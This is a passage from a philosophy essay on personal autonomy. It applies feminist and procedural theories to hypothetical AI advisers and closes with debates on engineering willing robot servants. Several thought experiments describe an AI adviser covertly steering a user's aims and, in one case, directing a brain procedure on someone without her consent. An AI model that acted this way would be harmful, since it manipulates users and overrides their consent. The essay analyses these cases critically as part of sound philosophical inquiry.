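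Buijsman and colleagues also consider how people form values. They propose that a person must at least be able to become aware of a shift in her values, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her most central commitments. Ana could meet this condition in the implanted case, because she could find out what happened. But she also needs to be able to judge the change well, which is a separate ability.

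Some of Buijsman and colleagues' proposals would help Ana practise. They recommend giving people their own tasks instead of having them correct an AI. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan separately, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged a problem. This took less work than using the usual two radiologists and detected cancer better, and the radiologist stayed in practice. Ana could similarly write down what she might do with the next twenty years before seeing the adviser's suggestions. Buijsman and colleagues also suggest warnings when a system faces an unfamiliar kind of input, periods of working without it, and friction that slows people down enough to reflect. They admit there is little evidence yet on warnings or friction. Existing methods of explaining an AI system's answers have not made users better at rejecting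 the wrong ones.

### The wife whose husband was a doctor

Benson later revised his account, partly because he wanted to keep autonomy separate from responsibility. In 1994 he described a woman who is excitable, imaginative and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, treats her personality as a medical problem and regards her as "hysterical." She trusts him, and the scientific establishment supports him. She comes to believe she is incompetent and loses her sense of her own worth.

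As Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the woman's critical reasoning is intact. She doesn't resist what is happening to her because she has accepted it for reasons that she and her society respect. Benson concludes that autonomy also requires a sense of one's own worth. By this he means that a person must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct when faced with demands she thinks others might appropriately make of her.

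A user who trusts a more reliable AI adviser resembles this wife in some ways, since each has respectable grounds for thinking that someone else judges better than she does. The adviser's good intentions don't distinguish the two cases, because the husband in Benson's story need not be lying. A more promising difference is that the husband is wrong about his wife, while the adviser really is more reliable than the user. But even if the husband had made better decisions than his wife, she could still have lost her sense that she could answer for her own life.

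What the user comes to believe about herself therefore matters more than whether the adviser is reliable. She can think that it is better than she is at choosing projects and still regard the decision to follow it as hers and defend it, but she can't do this if she thinks that she is not the sort of person whose decisions count. *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy* (2023) supports a distinction of this kind. It argues that autonomy requires appropriate trust, because a person who mistrusts others inappropriately closes herself to criticism she needs. But being open to correction also makes a person vulnerable to manipulation. Benson's wife lost confidence in herself because she was open to correction.

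An adviser could do similar damage while leading someone to a worthwhile aim. Suppose it reminded Ana of the choir she left, the Italian she gave up and the novel she never finished, and often remarked that her enthusiasms do not last. After some months, she took up the estuary project because she no longer believed that any idea of her own could be worth pursuing. Benson would still have grounds to deny that her aim is autonomous, even though the project is good and subordinates nobody, and everything the adviser said was true.

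Metz, in *Unlearning Agency*, describes a much more extreme process, in which cults undermine or destroy people's sense of self and their competence as agents. Some members of the Heaven's Gate cult volunteered for castration in accordance with their beliefs. Metz's explanation of what went wrong with them does not depend only on the harm they did themselves, because people whom a cult broke down in the same way and then sent to plant eelgrass would have suffered the same loss.

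It is hard to infer from damage to a person whether one of her aims is her own. Ana's loss of confidence affects her whole life, but it would be strange to conclude that even her old love of birds is no longer hers. A defender of Benson could count the damage against an aim only if the aim depends on it. If Ana would go back to the cello as soon as she recovered her confidence, the estuary aim depended on her low opinion of herself. If she would carry on with the estuary even then, it is much easier to call the aim hers.

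### Self-trust and self-respect

In *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem* (1993), Trudy Govier similarly argues that people need a basic trust in themselves to function autonomously, though they can trust themselves too much, and self-trust is compatible with trusting others. Reflecting on an aim is of little use to someone who doubts every conclusion she reaches. Govier draws on the experiences of women who survived rape or incest, who tended to blame themselves and lose confidence in their competence and judgment. Govier's requirement of self-trust could fit a procedural account, because she treats self-trust as necessary for reflection.

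Carolyn McLeod's version is more clearly substantive. She defines self-trust as optimism about one's competence and moral integrity, and thinks acting autonomously involves meeting moral responsibilities to oneself. In one of her examples, a woman is distraught after miscarrying at six weeks. People tell such women that it was "a blessing in disguise," and because nobody responds to her grief, she becomes unsure that she can put her feelings into words. The hidden adviser does something similar on a small scale when it responds blandly to every mention of the cello, and Ana may come to doubt that she was ever really interested in it.

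McLeod requires self-trust to be justified, which is awkward when a person has good reason to distrust herself. Suppose Ana has always chosen badly and knows it. If she trusts her own choices, her trust is unjustified, and if she doesn't, she has no self-trust. Either way she lacks what McLeod requires, even though distrusting herself shows good judgment. The abstract of *Self‐Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy* similarly treats both too much and too little self-trust as threats to autonomy, but this does not help someone for whom the right amount is very little. McLeod's best reply is probably that competence varies by task. Ana may be bad at choosing projects but good at choosing whom to ask, and she could justifiably trust herself to do that.

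Meyers thinks that autonomy requires self-respect. As Lee explains, Meyers distinguishes a moral conception of self-respect from a psychological one. On the moral conception, a person owes it to herself to uphold her dignity and resist attacks on her rights. On the psychological conception, she respects herself as long as she lives up to whatever she considers worthy of her. Meyers thinks that the macho male's psychological self-respect is defective because he respects a role that his society approves of, rather than himself as someone who governs his own life.

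This diagnosis also fits Ana in the inherited-norm case. The adviser praises women who adapted, and Ana may be very proud of being a good wife. She has plenty of psychological self-respect, but it rests on a role that ranks her own projects below her husband's. However, Meyers also objects that the macho male did not take up his role autonomously. If proper self-respect requires an autonomously chosen role, it can't help explain what makes a choice autonomous, because the explanation would be circular. *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect* (Wilson, 2020) argues that self-respect is necessary for autonomous choice, so it would need a conception of self-respect that does not already include autonomy.

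In the open case, Ana passes all the tests of self-regard because she argued with her adviser as someone whose opinion counts. In the hidden case, she may feel sure of herself, and Benson and Govier would have little to object to unless the bland replies had shaken her. McLeod could still question whether her confidence is justified, since Ana overestimates how much she did herself to find her calling. The implanted aim does nothing to Ana's self-regard overnight, but learning about the procedure might damage it badly. Oddly, the discovery would then threaten her autonomy more than the procedure did.

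The deference case is difficult for Govier, because Ana seldom relies on her own judgment. Benson's verdict depends on whether she still thinks she is competent to answer for her policy. In the inherited-norm case, she probably passes Benson's test, because someone who has fully accepted a norm can feel competent to answer for herself in its terms, and may even defend it with unusual confidence. Stoljar makes this objection about the student who tries to meet the fashion industry's standards.

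### By whose standards?

To decide whether Ana can recognise a bad recommendation, someone has to say which recommendations are bad. Wolf appeals to objective moral reasons. Faraci and Shoemaker object that this assumes moral facts that sane people can recognise much as they recognise facts about physical objects. Some philosophers deny that there are moral facts, and others think they are the product of agreement among reasonable people. Russell thinks it is too idealistic to expect all members of a moral community to agree about moral reasons, or to treat any disagreement as a failure of rationality.

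Benson's early view avoids objective standards by using those of a person's friends, family, workplace and neighbourhood. But the student applies the fashion industry's standards very skilfully, so she is competent by those standards. Ana, in the inherited-norm case, is also competent if the people around her think as her adviser does. Benson recognised that where the prevailing norms belittle women, a woman who becomes good at judging by them may be learning to belittle herself.

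Defenders of a competence requirement can point out that procedural accounts rely on standards too. Christman requires reflection to be minimally rational and free of distorting factors, and someone has to decide what counts as rational or distorting. This is a fair point, but people disagree much less about what counts as consistent than about moral questions such as what wives owe their husbands.

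They could also use Ana's own standards. The sea wall is a bad recommendation given what she cares about, and no outsider has to decide whether she should care about fish. But JoJo could pass this check too. If a courtier advised him to show mercy, he would notice at once that the advice conflicted with his values.

The test could instead use recommendations that almost every moral outlook would condemn. If the adviser told Ana to empty her mother's savings account to pay for eelgrass and she saw nothing wrong with that, hardly anyone would defend her judgment. JoJo would fail this version of the test, but it can't settle the inherited-norm case, where many people accept the disputed standard.

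The most promising reply for that case is to ask whether Ana can understand and weigh a rival norm. She might show this by explaining why some couples take turns putting their careers first, in terms those couples would accept, and saying what would persuade her to do the same. If she could do this and still chose to support her husband, her competence would not depend on who is right about marriage. This test is close to Westlund's answerability, but it examines what Ana can consider as well as whether she feels she owes an answer.

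Even this standard cannot apply to everything. Many decent people could not make a sympathetic case for torture or say what would persuade them to take it up, and nobody thinks worse of their judgment for it. Wolf can explain why this inability is no defect, since on her view they can already see what matters. A theorist who wants to avoid relying on moral truth needs another reason why Ana should be able to take the rival view of marriage seriously but need not do the same for JoJo's view of torture.

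## Testing the content of the aim

Strong substantive theorists openly rely on moral truth. On their accounts, a woman's aim can fail to be her own because of its content, even if she reflects well, trusts her own judgment and understands the rival views. These theorists disagree about what disqualifies an aim.

### What makes an aim unacceptable

Hill was puzzled that a submissive housewife's servility seems morally defective even though, if she sacrifices only her own interests, other people seem to have no right to complain. His answer, as Stoljar summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that she fails to treat herself as a moral equal. Stoljar lists this among strong substantive accounts of autonomy. But Hill was asking whether servility can be a vice, and a proceduralist can agree that it is one and still think the wife chose it for herself.

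Anita Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, criticises the usual way of correcting people's desires by working out what they would want if they had full information and no psychosis. A woman could meet both conditions and still want to serve a man slavishly. Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant, that the desire must not be irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth. In her chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, Stoljar interprets Superson as holding that desires for one's own oppression are irrational and also impair autonomy.

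Susan Babbitt appeals to a person's objective interests. She thinks that a life of autonomy would be better for the Deferential Wife than one of subservience. In Babbitt's view, being inferior to men is part of the wife's identity, so she would probably still choose deference even if she had complete information, reasoned well about means and ends, and could vividly imagine the consequences of everything she might do. She might use the extra information to serve her husband better.

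In *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory*, Sonya Charles (2006) doubted that feminists should use the concept of autonomy at all, arguing that philosophers cannot free it from certain assumptions, such as that people have unified selves and can see into them. But in *How should feminist autonomy theorists respond to the problem of internalized oppression?*, Charles (2010) began to build a strong substantive theory of autonomy. According to Garnett, she holds that false beliefs undermine autonomy if they lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. In an earlier essay on Luker's women, Stoljar had also objected to norms that are both false and oppressive.

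Critics such as Friedman and Meyers object that, on strong substantive theories, women cannot make certain choices autonomously. Charles replies in her dissertation that Benson's early account, which she counts as strong, restricts the beliefs behind a choice rather than the choice itself. On that account, a woman can wear make-up autonomously, but not if she does so because she believes that her worth depends on attracting men. Benson also discusses Angela Davis's account of enslaved women who cared for their own families, work that slaveholders took for granted but that helped oppressed people survive.

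If the content of an aim includes the person's reason for it, putting a husband's career first can be acceptable. Ana might do it for two years because he is running a vaccine trial. In the inherited-norm case, she does it because she thinks good wives come second.

### Ana's aims

Ana's estuary aim passes these tests in the open, hidden and implanted cases, since someone who considers herself anyone's equal can aim to restore an estuary. It passes Babbitt's test even though Ana might have been happier playing the cello. As Stoljar describes it, that test requires only that a choice be consistent with a person's interests, and a good project can be consistent with them without being the best one.

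Assuming that wives do not owe their husbands this kind of support, the inherited-norm aim fails. Ana would be unlikely to adopt it for this reason if she thought her own projects mattered as much as her husband's. The belief behind it is false, puts her below him, and helps keep other wives in the same position. The developers meant well, as would a loving grandmother who taught her the same norm, but such intentions are not part of what Ana aims at or why.

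The deference case is harder. The Deferential Wife counts her own interests as less important than her husband's, whereas Ana follows the adviser because its suggestions have worked out better for her, much as an investor hands her savings to a good broker. Ana may think of herself as anyone's equal, so Hill and Superson might not object. Charles's conditions don't obviously apply either, because Ana may well be right that the adviser chooses better than she does.

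Babbitt would probably object that choosing for herself is in Ana's interest and that she has given it up. Friedman describes a similar view, on which choosing to live in a servile or thoroughly subordinate way conflicts with the value of autonomy itself. On this view, the adviser's kindness is irrelevant, because a servant whose master orders only what is good for her still obeys him.

Garnett's distinction between a doctor's judgment and a doctor's wishes offers Ana some defence. Suppose she discovered that the adviser had judged the cello best for her but recommended the estuary because the adviser's developers wanted publicity. She would be relying on the adviser's judgment if she took up the cello, as a sensible patient relies on a doctor's, but obeying the adviser if she went to the estuary. However, a patient already wants to be well, while Ana relies on the adviser to decide what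 she wants. Garnett allows that deferring to another's judgment can also undermine autonomy, but he does not try to say when.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether someone has an aim like Ana's. Garnett points out that people who defer can be good at finding other reasons for what they do. In the spring Ana might speak movingly about fish, and in the autumn just as movingly about Bach. People can also look deferential when they are not. Garnett imagines a woman who has always wanted a grand, conservative life and marries a man who wants his wife to live that way. She seems to obey him, but if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would find another husband. Similarly, someone who would switch to a rival adviser as soon as her current one mentioned the cello is not deferring to her current one.

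### False norms and oppressive norms

The norms that worry Stoljar and Charles are both false and oppressive. An AI adviser could easily lead people to aims that rest on something false but harmless, or on something true that helps to oppress them.

Suppose an AI adviser misreads an old map and convinces Owen, a retired postman, that the milestones in his county hide a message from a medieval astronomer, and that finding it would be one of the great discoveries of the age. There is no message, but Owen spends ten happy years photographing milestones, and the walking does him good. His belief is false, but it doesn't subordinate anyone or support an unjust order, so he passes Stoljar's test and the one Charles proposes. He also passes Superson's, since people who appreciate their equal worth can search for hidden messages. Babbitt could object if devoting years to a mistake is against a person's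 interests, though that is hard to show when the years were so good.

Still, Owen would probably stop at once if he learned the truth, which is some reason to doubt that he is living by an aim of his own. If the explanation were that any false belief is disqualifying, then a scientist who followed the evidence and spent her career on a theory that turned out to be wrong would not have had her own aim either. As Charles recounts, Christman rejects this kind of requirement because people who fail it may be acting on considered and consistent reasons.

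Some self-deception may protect autonomy. Stoljar's chapter discusses Henry Richardson's view that autonomous people act on a conception of objective moral reasons. His example is Stryver in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, who learns that he cannot marry Lucie Manette and then persuades himself that he never wanted to. Richardson thinks this self-deception preserves Stryver's autonomy because it promotes his self-respect.

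An adviser could also help perpetuate oppression by telling the truth. Ann Cudd, whom Stoljar also discusses, considers couples deciding which parent should stay at home. A couple in which the wife earns £30,000 and the husband £40,000 will have £10,000 a year more if she stays at home than if he does. Women earn less than men on average, so many couples will reach the same conclusion. Their choices reinforce the impression that women are mainly unpaid carers, which worsens women's job prospects.

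Suppose an AI adviser does this sum correctly for each of the ten million couples who consult it. Many of the wives come to aim at a life at home, relying only on true beliefs about money. Charles's proposed condition would not count against their aims, because it covers only false beliefs. Yet the advice might do as much to keep women subordinate as the slanted advice in the inherited-norm case.

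### Freedom to do otherwise

Stoljar's chapter offers a way to include such wives. By 2014, she still thought that a substantive account was needed to explain what is wrong with desires for one's own oppression, but she no longer thought that the account had to restrict the content of preferences. She develops Elster's suggestion that if a person is free to do something and also free not to do it, necessity has not shaped her desire to do it. One of her examples, taken from Khader, is a Javanese woman who goes hungry. As a child, the woman heard that women, being superior to men, ought to practise self-discipline. Stoljar suggests that the woman wants to go hungry only because she is not free to flout such norms.

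Taken literally, Elster's condition rules out too much. Nussbaum points out that a short person may reasonably stop wanting to play professional basketball, and someone with a weak voice may stop wanting to sing opera. Stoljar follows her in treating the freedom to do otherwise as a moral condition. On Stoljar's account, a preference lacks autonomy if a person has adjusted it to her options only because unjust social circumstances have limited them. Joseph Raz similarly holds that an autonomous person must have many morally acceptable options. Someone who has enough of them can also autonomously choose a bad option. For example, she could autonomously become a bullfighter even if bullfighting were a bad way to live.

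In the inherited-norm case, Ana's aim may unexpectedly pass this test, even though the norm behind it is as false and oppressive as before. She is rich and could live comfortably without putting her husband's career first, so she seems free to do otherwise. Stoljar could reply that even affluent women have worse options than comparable men, perhaps because people would judge Ana more harshly than her husband for refusing to adapt. That may be true of most wives, but an AI adviser could give the same slanted advice in a town where nobody would judge Ana for refusing. Girls who grow up with an oppressive norm usually face people who enforce it, whereas a user could learn one from an adviser without that pressure.

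The aim of restoring estuaries could also fail Stoljar's condition, however worthwhile the work. It would fail if a woman came to love the work only because prejudice had closed every other job to her. Ana has plenty of alternatives, so she meets the condition in the open case. Raz separately requires freedom from manipulation, which would count against the hidden adviser, but that requirement is not about the content of her aim.

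### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The significance of passing a content test depends on whether acceptable content is necessary or sufficient for autonomy. If it is only necessary, Ana's implanted aim may still fail other tests, such as Christman's test of its history. If it is sufficient, her aim is autonomous whether she came to it through weeks of argument or through an overnight procedure.

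Stoljar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two versions of the content test. She first says that, for strong substantive theorists, some preferences are incompatible with autonomy because of their content, which makes acceptable content necessary for autonomy. Later she writes that, on these accounts, a preference is autonomous "if and only if" its content matches something in the world that is morally permissible or correct. Read strictly, this makes acceptable content sufficient as well. Almost any harmless desire would then be autonomous, including one that a hypnotist had planted.

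The theorists she discusses do not seem to go that far. Hill identifies one mistake, and someone who avoids it can still make others. Superson presents her condition as adding to the informed desire tests, so she presumably keeps their requirements too. Babbitt, in Stoljar's summary, holds that people are autonomous in a "thick" sense only if their choices fit their interests, which makes this fit a necessary condition.

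Charles's position is less clear from Garnett's description. Garnett describes it as the view that autonomy is "undermined only by" false beliefs that lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. He probably means only that other false beliefs leave autonomy intact, since he is discussing attempts to specify which false beliefs matter. Taken literally, the description would mean that even hypnosis could not undermine autonomy.

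If acceptable content is necessary but not sufficient for an aim to be Ana's, a theorist can use a content test only to show that an aim is not hers. To distinguish the open case from the hidden and implanted ones, the theorist would need a further condition, either on how Ana came to have the aim or on her abilities. The theorist would then face the same difficulties with those cases as other theorists.

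### Correcting the Deferential Wife

Suppose the Deferential Wife uses an AI system to plan her household. One night, without her knowledge, it directs a procedure on her brain like the one in Ana's implanted case. The procedure replaces her belief that her interests matter less than her husband's with the belief that they matter equally. At breakfast her husband mentions a job in another city, and for the first time she tells him she would rather stay near her friends.

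Her new outlook passes the tests that her old one failed. She regards herself as an equal, this belief is true, and acting on it is in her interests. If acceptable content were sufficient for autonomy, the AI system would have made her autonomous in her sleep. If such content is only necessary, the system has removed one obstacle to her autonomy and may have created another.

The historical tests count against the change. The wife was proud to serve her husband, so she would probably have resisted the procedure if she had watched it happen, in which case her new belief would fail Christman's 1991 test. His 2009 test depends on how she would react now to learning about the procedure. She might be glad to have the belief but furious about the method. The procedure may even have made her more likely to object to it, because someone who thinks she matters as much as other people has more reason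 to resent being altered without her consent.

If Babbitt is right, the wife might never have reached this belief by thinking harder. If she would still choose deference even when ideally informed, a proceduralist who wants her to reason her way out of it may be asking for something she can't do. Babbitt thinks she needs a conversion in her sense of self, so that habitual servility no longer defines it, and the procedure appears to have given her that conversion.

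But it doesn't follow that any way of converting her would be acceptable. The title of Babbitt's essay refers to the role of "transformation experiences" in rational deliberation, which suggests something that a person lives through and learns from. Suppose instead that the wife took over the accounts of a village theatre when the treasurer fell ill. She turned out to be good at it, people waited to hear what she thought, and she began to wonder why nobody did that at home. She still would not have argued her way to equality, but she would have evidence that her opinion was worth having. If her husband asked why she had changed, she could tell him about the theatre, whereas after the overnight procedure she would have no idea what to say.

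A well-meaning AI system could try to bring about this slower conversion openly by telling the wife that it thinks she undervalues herself. It could also suggest that she help at the theatre, though she would probably ask her husband before doing so.

### Self-rule and right-rule

Benson objects that strong substantive accounts confuse self-rule with right-rule, which is government by correct values. The altered wife illustrates the difference, because she now lives by correct values but an AI system chose them. Garnett remarks that a political community can govern itself badly. Conversely, an occupying army could give a country an excellent constitution, but the citizens would not be governing themselves by receiving it.

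Garnett raises a related problem for Charles. A belief that leads to subordination may reduce a person's self-government later, but that doesn't show that she lacks it now. For example, someone who thinks she ought to sell herself into servitude tomorrow may still be governing herself now.

A theorist who treats acceptable content as necessary but not sufficient for autonomy can agree that the altered wife does not yet govern herself. The theorist must still explain why the wife failed to govern herself before the procedure. She can point to the wife's false belief that her husband's wishes should settle what she did, which concerns who governs her, unlike a false belief about the age of the earth. Similarly, if a parliament resolves to enact whatever a neighbouring king wants, the country has stopped governing itself, even if the members voted freely and the king wants good laws.

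This reply doesn't require people to live by correct values in general. Owen can keep looking for his message, and a bullfighter can keep fighting bulls, because neither has handed over the direction of his life. The reply also explains why Ana's policy in the deference case is not autonomous even if her adviser is kind.

A proceduralist could answer with Garnett's example of a woman who has always dreamed of serving her country, freely joins the army in wartime, and then has to obey orders. She has autonomously chosen a less autonomous life. If adopting Ana's policy is like enlisting, the policy is her own, but the estuary project she pursues under it is less fully hers. The two sides would then agree that Ana has given up some self-government and disagree only about whether the policy of giving it up can be her own.

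Defending content tests in this way has a drawback in the inherited-norm case. Garnett contrasts the Deferential Wife with a Doting Wife, who puts her husband's interests far above her own but does not simply do what he wants. She would refuse to help him keep smoking, for example. Garnett denies that her devotion makes her less autonomous. Parents of babies and couples who dote on each other equally care just as much about another person, but their love doesn't seem to stop them governing themselves. He thinks the problem with the Doting Wife's marriage is injustice, because both spouses look after the husband's interests and neither looks after hers.

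In the inherited-norm case, Ana seems closer to the Doting Wife. She puts her husband's career first, and she might urge him to accept a promotion that he would rather turn down. If so, she has not handed him control of her life, and the reply to Benson gives no reason to deny that her aim is her own. A strong substantive theorist could insist that Ana differs from a devoted parent, because she believes that wives come second, while the parent doesn't believe that adults matter less than babies. But Ana's belief is a failure to respect herself as an equal, which Hill thought was a moral defect. The theorist needs a further argument to show that it is also a failure to govern herself.

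## What the verdicts show about the accounts

The inherited-norm case is awkward for both proceduralists and strong substantive theorists, and one case is not enough to choose between their accounts, so the table gives the verdicts on all five cases. In the last column, "passes" means only that the aim's content is no obstacle.

| Case | Procedural accounts | Weak substantive accounts | Strong substantive accounts |
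|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Hers | Hers | Passes |
| Hidden | Hers for Frankfurt; doubtful for Dworkin; for Christman, depends on how she would take the truth | Probably hers for Benson and Govier; not hers if she must be able to reject a bad recommendation | Passes |
| Implanted | Hers for Frankfurt; probably not hers on Christman's 1991 test; uncertain on his 2009 test | Her self-regard is intact, but at first she lacks the reasons Wolf requires | Passes |
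| Deference | Hers for Frankfurt; doubtful for Meyers; for Westlund, depends on whether she answers for it herself | Doubtful for Govier; for Benson, depends on whether she feels competent to answer for it | May pass for Hill and Superson; probably fails for Babbitt |
| Inherited norm | Hers, unless the adviser's slant is a distorting factor | Probably hers for Benson; not hers for Wolf if she cannot see that the norm is false | Fails, if the norm is false |

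Proceduralists disagree most about the hidden and implanted cases, which strong substantive theorists cannot distinguish from the open case by the content of the aim. But only strong substantive theorists reject the inherited-norm aim as a group, so much of the argument for their view depends on comparing that case with the open one. The adviser's slant also changed which reasons Ana heard, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the aim's content.

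### Changing one feature at a time

To isolate the effect of an aim's content, suppose that the overnight procedure had left Ana wanting to put her husband's career first because she thinks wives come second. The rest of the implanted case stays the same, including her ignorance of the procedure and how easily she could drop the aim. Most people would probably think this aim worse to wake up with than a love of estuaries. A strong substantive theorist can explain the difference by saying that only the estuary aim could be Ana's own. But neither aim came from her, and it is hard to see how one could be more foreign to her than the other, while they clearly differ in how bad the result is for her.

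Suppose the same change is made to the open case. An adviser with no slant describes several views of marriage, gives the best arguments for each, and points out what a wife risks by giving up her own work. After weeks of argument, Ana concludes that wives should come second. A strong substantive theorist must still deny that the aim is hers, but the denial is less convincing here because Ana resembles an adult convert to a strict religion, whose friends may deplore her faith without doubting that it is hers. If so, part of the doubt about the original inherited-norm case came from the slant. Stoljar could reply that Ana grew up among people who believed the norm, which prepared her to find the arguments persuasive. That may well be true, but it concerns how she came to her aim, so a proceduralist can make the same point.

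Cases that differ only in how someone acquired an aim favour historical accounts. Ana wants to restore the same estuary in the open, hidden and implanted cases. Christman and Dworkin can explain why the implanted aim seems less hers, but Frankfurt and a theorist who looks only at content cannot. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, retells a story of Mele's that supports the same conclusion. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way, until a dean who disapproves of her hypnotises her into a psychological twin of Ann. Bales finds it natural to think that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has severely impaired Beth's autonomy. The content of the aim cannot explain the difference, since scholarship is as respectable an aim for Beth as for Ann.

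Wolf can explain some of it. On the first morning, Beth wants to work hard but doesn't yet appreciate what is good about the work. After a few years in the library she may appreciate it as well as Ann does, and then Wolf's account gives no reason to distinguish them. A historical theorist could still insist that Beth's aim is not her own. But by then Beth has had years to test it, and the hypnosis looks more like an odd way to acquire the aim than a continuing defect in it.

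The remaining feature is motive. Suppose two companies' advisers secretly steer Ana to the estuary with identical articles and the same mix of warm and bland replies. One company wants her to live well, while the other owns land beside the estuary and expects its price to rise. Frankfurt and the content theorists have to treat the resulting aims alike. Christman's 2009 test can distinguish them, because an adequate account of how Ana came by her aim includes the company's motive, and she might forgive secret steering meant to help her but not steering meant to make the company money. If she would react the same way to both, his test gives the same verdict on both.

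Motive also usually matters because it affects what an adviser would do next. If Ana lost interest, the kind company's adviser would let her go, and the landowner's would try harder to keep her. But suppose a regulator required the landowner's adviser to let her go too. The only remaining difference would be that the landowner used her. Ana could complain bitterly about that and still regard the estuary as her life's work.

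### What is left of the feminist intuition

None of the five explanations of the feminist intuition counts against the estuary aim. So if the doubts about the hidden and implanted cases are right, none of the five can fully explain what makes an aim someone's own, though they might still explain part of it.

Falsity is a poor explanation for why an aim is not a person's own, because it would imply that the convert's faith is not her own whenever her religion is false. Harm to the group does not explain it either. Feminists have good reason to worry about ten million wives taking the same advice, but that worry does not depend on whether each wife's aim is her own.

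An unjust origin is at least a fact about how someone came to have an aim, so proceduralists can appeal to it. They can object to the adviser's slant by tracing it to societies that put husbands first, without first condemning the aim. This objection does not help with the hidden or implanted case, which need not involve an unjust social order. Proceduralists would also have to limit the objection so that it does not apply to the aims of people who fight injustice.

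Subordination works as an explanation only if it means aiming to let someone else direct one's life. This covers the Deferential Wife and perhaps Ana's policy in the deference case, but not a wife who is devoted to her husband's career without simply obeying him. The narrower explanation is more plausible than the original, but it leaves out the kind of case that substantive theorists most wanted to explain.

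The lost-capacity account does best, if it can apply to worthwhile aims as well as false norms. On this broader version, an aim is less a person's own if she would have kept it no matter how weak the case for it was. The verdicts then largely match those of the bad-recommendation check. Ana passes in the open case, and her aims in the other four cases are in doubt, though the implanted aim becomes less doubtful as she learns about the work.

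Those verdicts seem about right, but Stoljar's explanation has changed considerably to produce them. It no longer requires that the norm be false or oppressive, so it supports a weak substantive account, or a demanding procedural one, more than a strong one. Another problem is that the revised explanation would count against parents' love for their children. A defender could limit the condition to aims that people adopt for reasons, as Ana adopts the estuary for the sake of the fish, but would then need a separate account of love.

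### Walden Two and ordinary upbringing

Philosophers were arguing about well-meaning designers long before AI advisers existed. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), Frazier has founded a rural community whose planners train children from infancy to want what the community can give them. To teach patience, they give a child a lollipop dusted with sugar and let him eat it later in the day only if he has not licked it. The adults work about four hours a day, make music and get along with one another, and nobody needs to force them to do anything. When a visitor objects to this control, Frazier answers that if planners do not shape people, salesmen and demagogues will.

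Robert Kane, who thinks that free will is incompatible with determinism, uses the novel to argue that being able to do what one wants is not enough. The members of Walden Two can do what they want, but in Kane's view they lack a deeper freedom, because the planners, not the members, are ultimately responsible for what the members want. This challenges philosophers who think that free will and determinism are compatible. If the members reflect well and endorse their lives, these philosophers have to say whether the members lack anything that people shaped by genes and accident have. Some accept that the members lack nothing, while others look for a defect in the way the planners trained them.

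We can use this example without settling the free will debate. The members' aims are mostly decent and subordinate nobody, so a content test gives no reason to doubt that the aims are their own. Anyone who thinks something is missing must look at how the members acquired them. Christman's tests are as hard to apply here as in the implanted case, because the planners also trained the attitudes that the members would use to judge their training.

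A critic can object to only so much without also objecting to ordinary upbringing. Parents also teach patience before their children can judge its value, and some use sweets to do it. But most children also meet teachers, neighbours and friends who disagree with their parents, and no single planner arranges all these encounters. In this respect, an adviser that millions of people consult about everything might be more like Frazier's planners than like parents.

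A child's relation to what she learned also changes. Consider a girl who at four keeps her promises because her parents praise her for it. The same praise could have taught her to defer to her brothers. By fifteen she has broken a promise, seen a friend hurt by it and argued about when breaking one is justified. Her aim is much more clearly her own at fifteen, but its content is the same, so strong substantive theorists cannot explain the change by content. Walsh, who assesses autonomy at many moments, can explain it easily, and so can theorists who require an ability to judge. If they are right, the hidden adviser's worst fault is that it continues to keep the alternatives out of Ana's mind, not that it started her on the estuary.

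### Servants who want to serve

Frazier's planners wanted the members to live well, but designers could also make beings whose wants serve the designers. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building artificial persons who want, by design, to do work that humans find unpleasant, such as a robot that loves doing laundry. He denies that the robot would be a slave, because slaves work against their will. He also argues that a love of clean laundry is no more arbitrary than the human taste for tea.

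The usual objection is that making such robots would be like engineering humans to enjoy drudgery, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen shares the intuition that engineering humans this way is wrong but finds it hard to say why. He argues to followers of Kant that if the laundry-lover can be autonomous, people respect its ends by letting it do laundry, and if it cannot, they wrong it no more than they wrong a washing machine. Critics may say that it could have had a more fulfilling life. Petersen replies that a robot made to be a philosopher would have been a different individual, so nobody has taken a better life away from this one. He accepts that giving an existing person servile desires against her will would be wrong.

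Bales assumes that some future AI systems will matter morally, and argues that making them willing servants would impair their autonomy even if they were happy, were free to leave and had never wanted anything else. He gives two grounds, the content of the servants' desires and their origin. A servant that vacuums only because a human wants a clean room has derivative desires, meaning that everything it wants depends on what somebody else wants. Bales thinks it is more deeply servile than the Deferential Wife, who keeps many desires of her own. As for origin, the makers gave the servant its desires because those desires serve the makers, and Bales holds that this impairs its autonomy whatever the desires are for.

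The argument therefore relies on both the content and the origin of the aims, which Bales presents as separate problems. A being that came by chance to want to serve would have only the problem of content. Petersen's robot, which loves clean laundry for its own sake and doesn't care whether anyone wants the laundry done, would have only the problem of origin, so the dispute between Bales and Petersen depends largely on origin.

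Everyone's desires have some origin, so Bales needs to say which origins are objectionable. He considers two answers. In the first, which follows Mele, he suggests that makers compel a desire if they leave a being practically unable to shed it. A mere servant is in this position because it has no other desires that could lead it to change. This answer does not depend on the desire's content, and Bales accepts that desires unrelated to service would be just as objectionable if the being could not shed them. But by this standard, a laundry robot's desire to do laundry would not be objectionable if the robot had other interests and could grow tired of laundry.

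Bales prefers the answer that an influence is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency. His main example is giving a being derivative desires. He adds that makers show disrespect by creating a being that will lack self-respect, but he traces that lack to derivative desires too. So his preferred argument about the origin of desires depends largely on their content. For a robot that simply loves laundry, the remaining objection is that its makers treated it as a tool.

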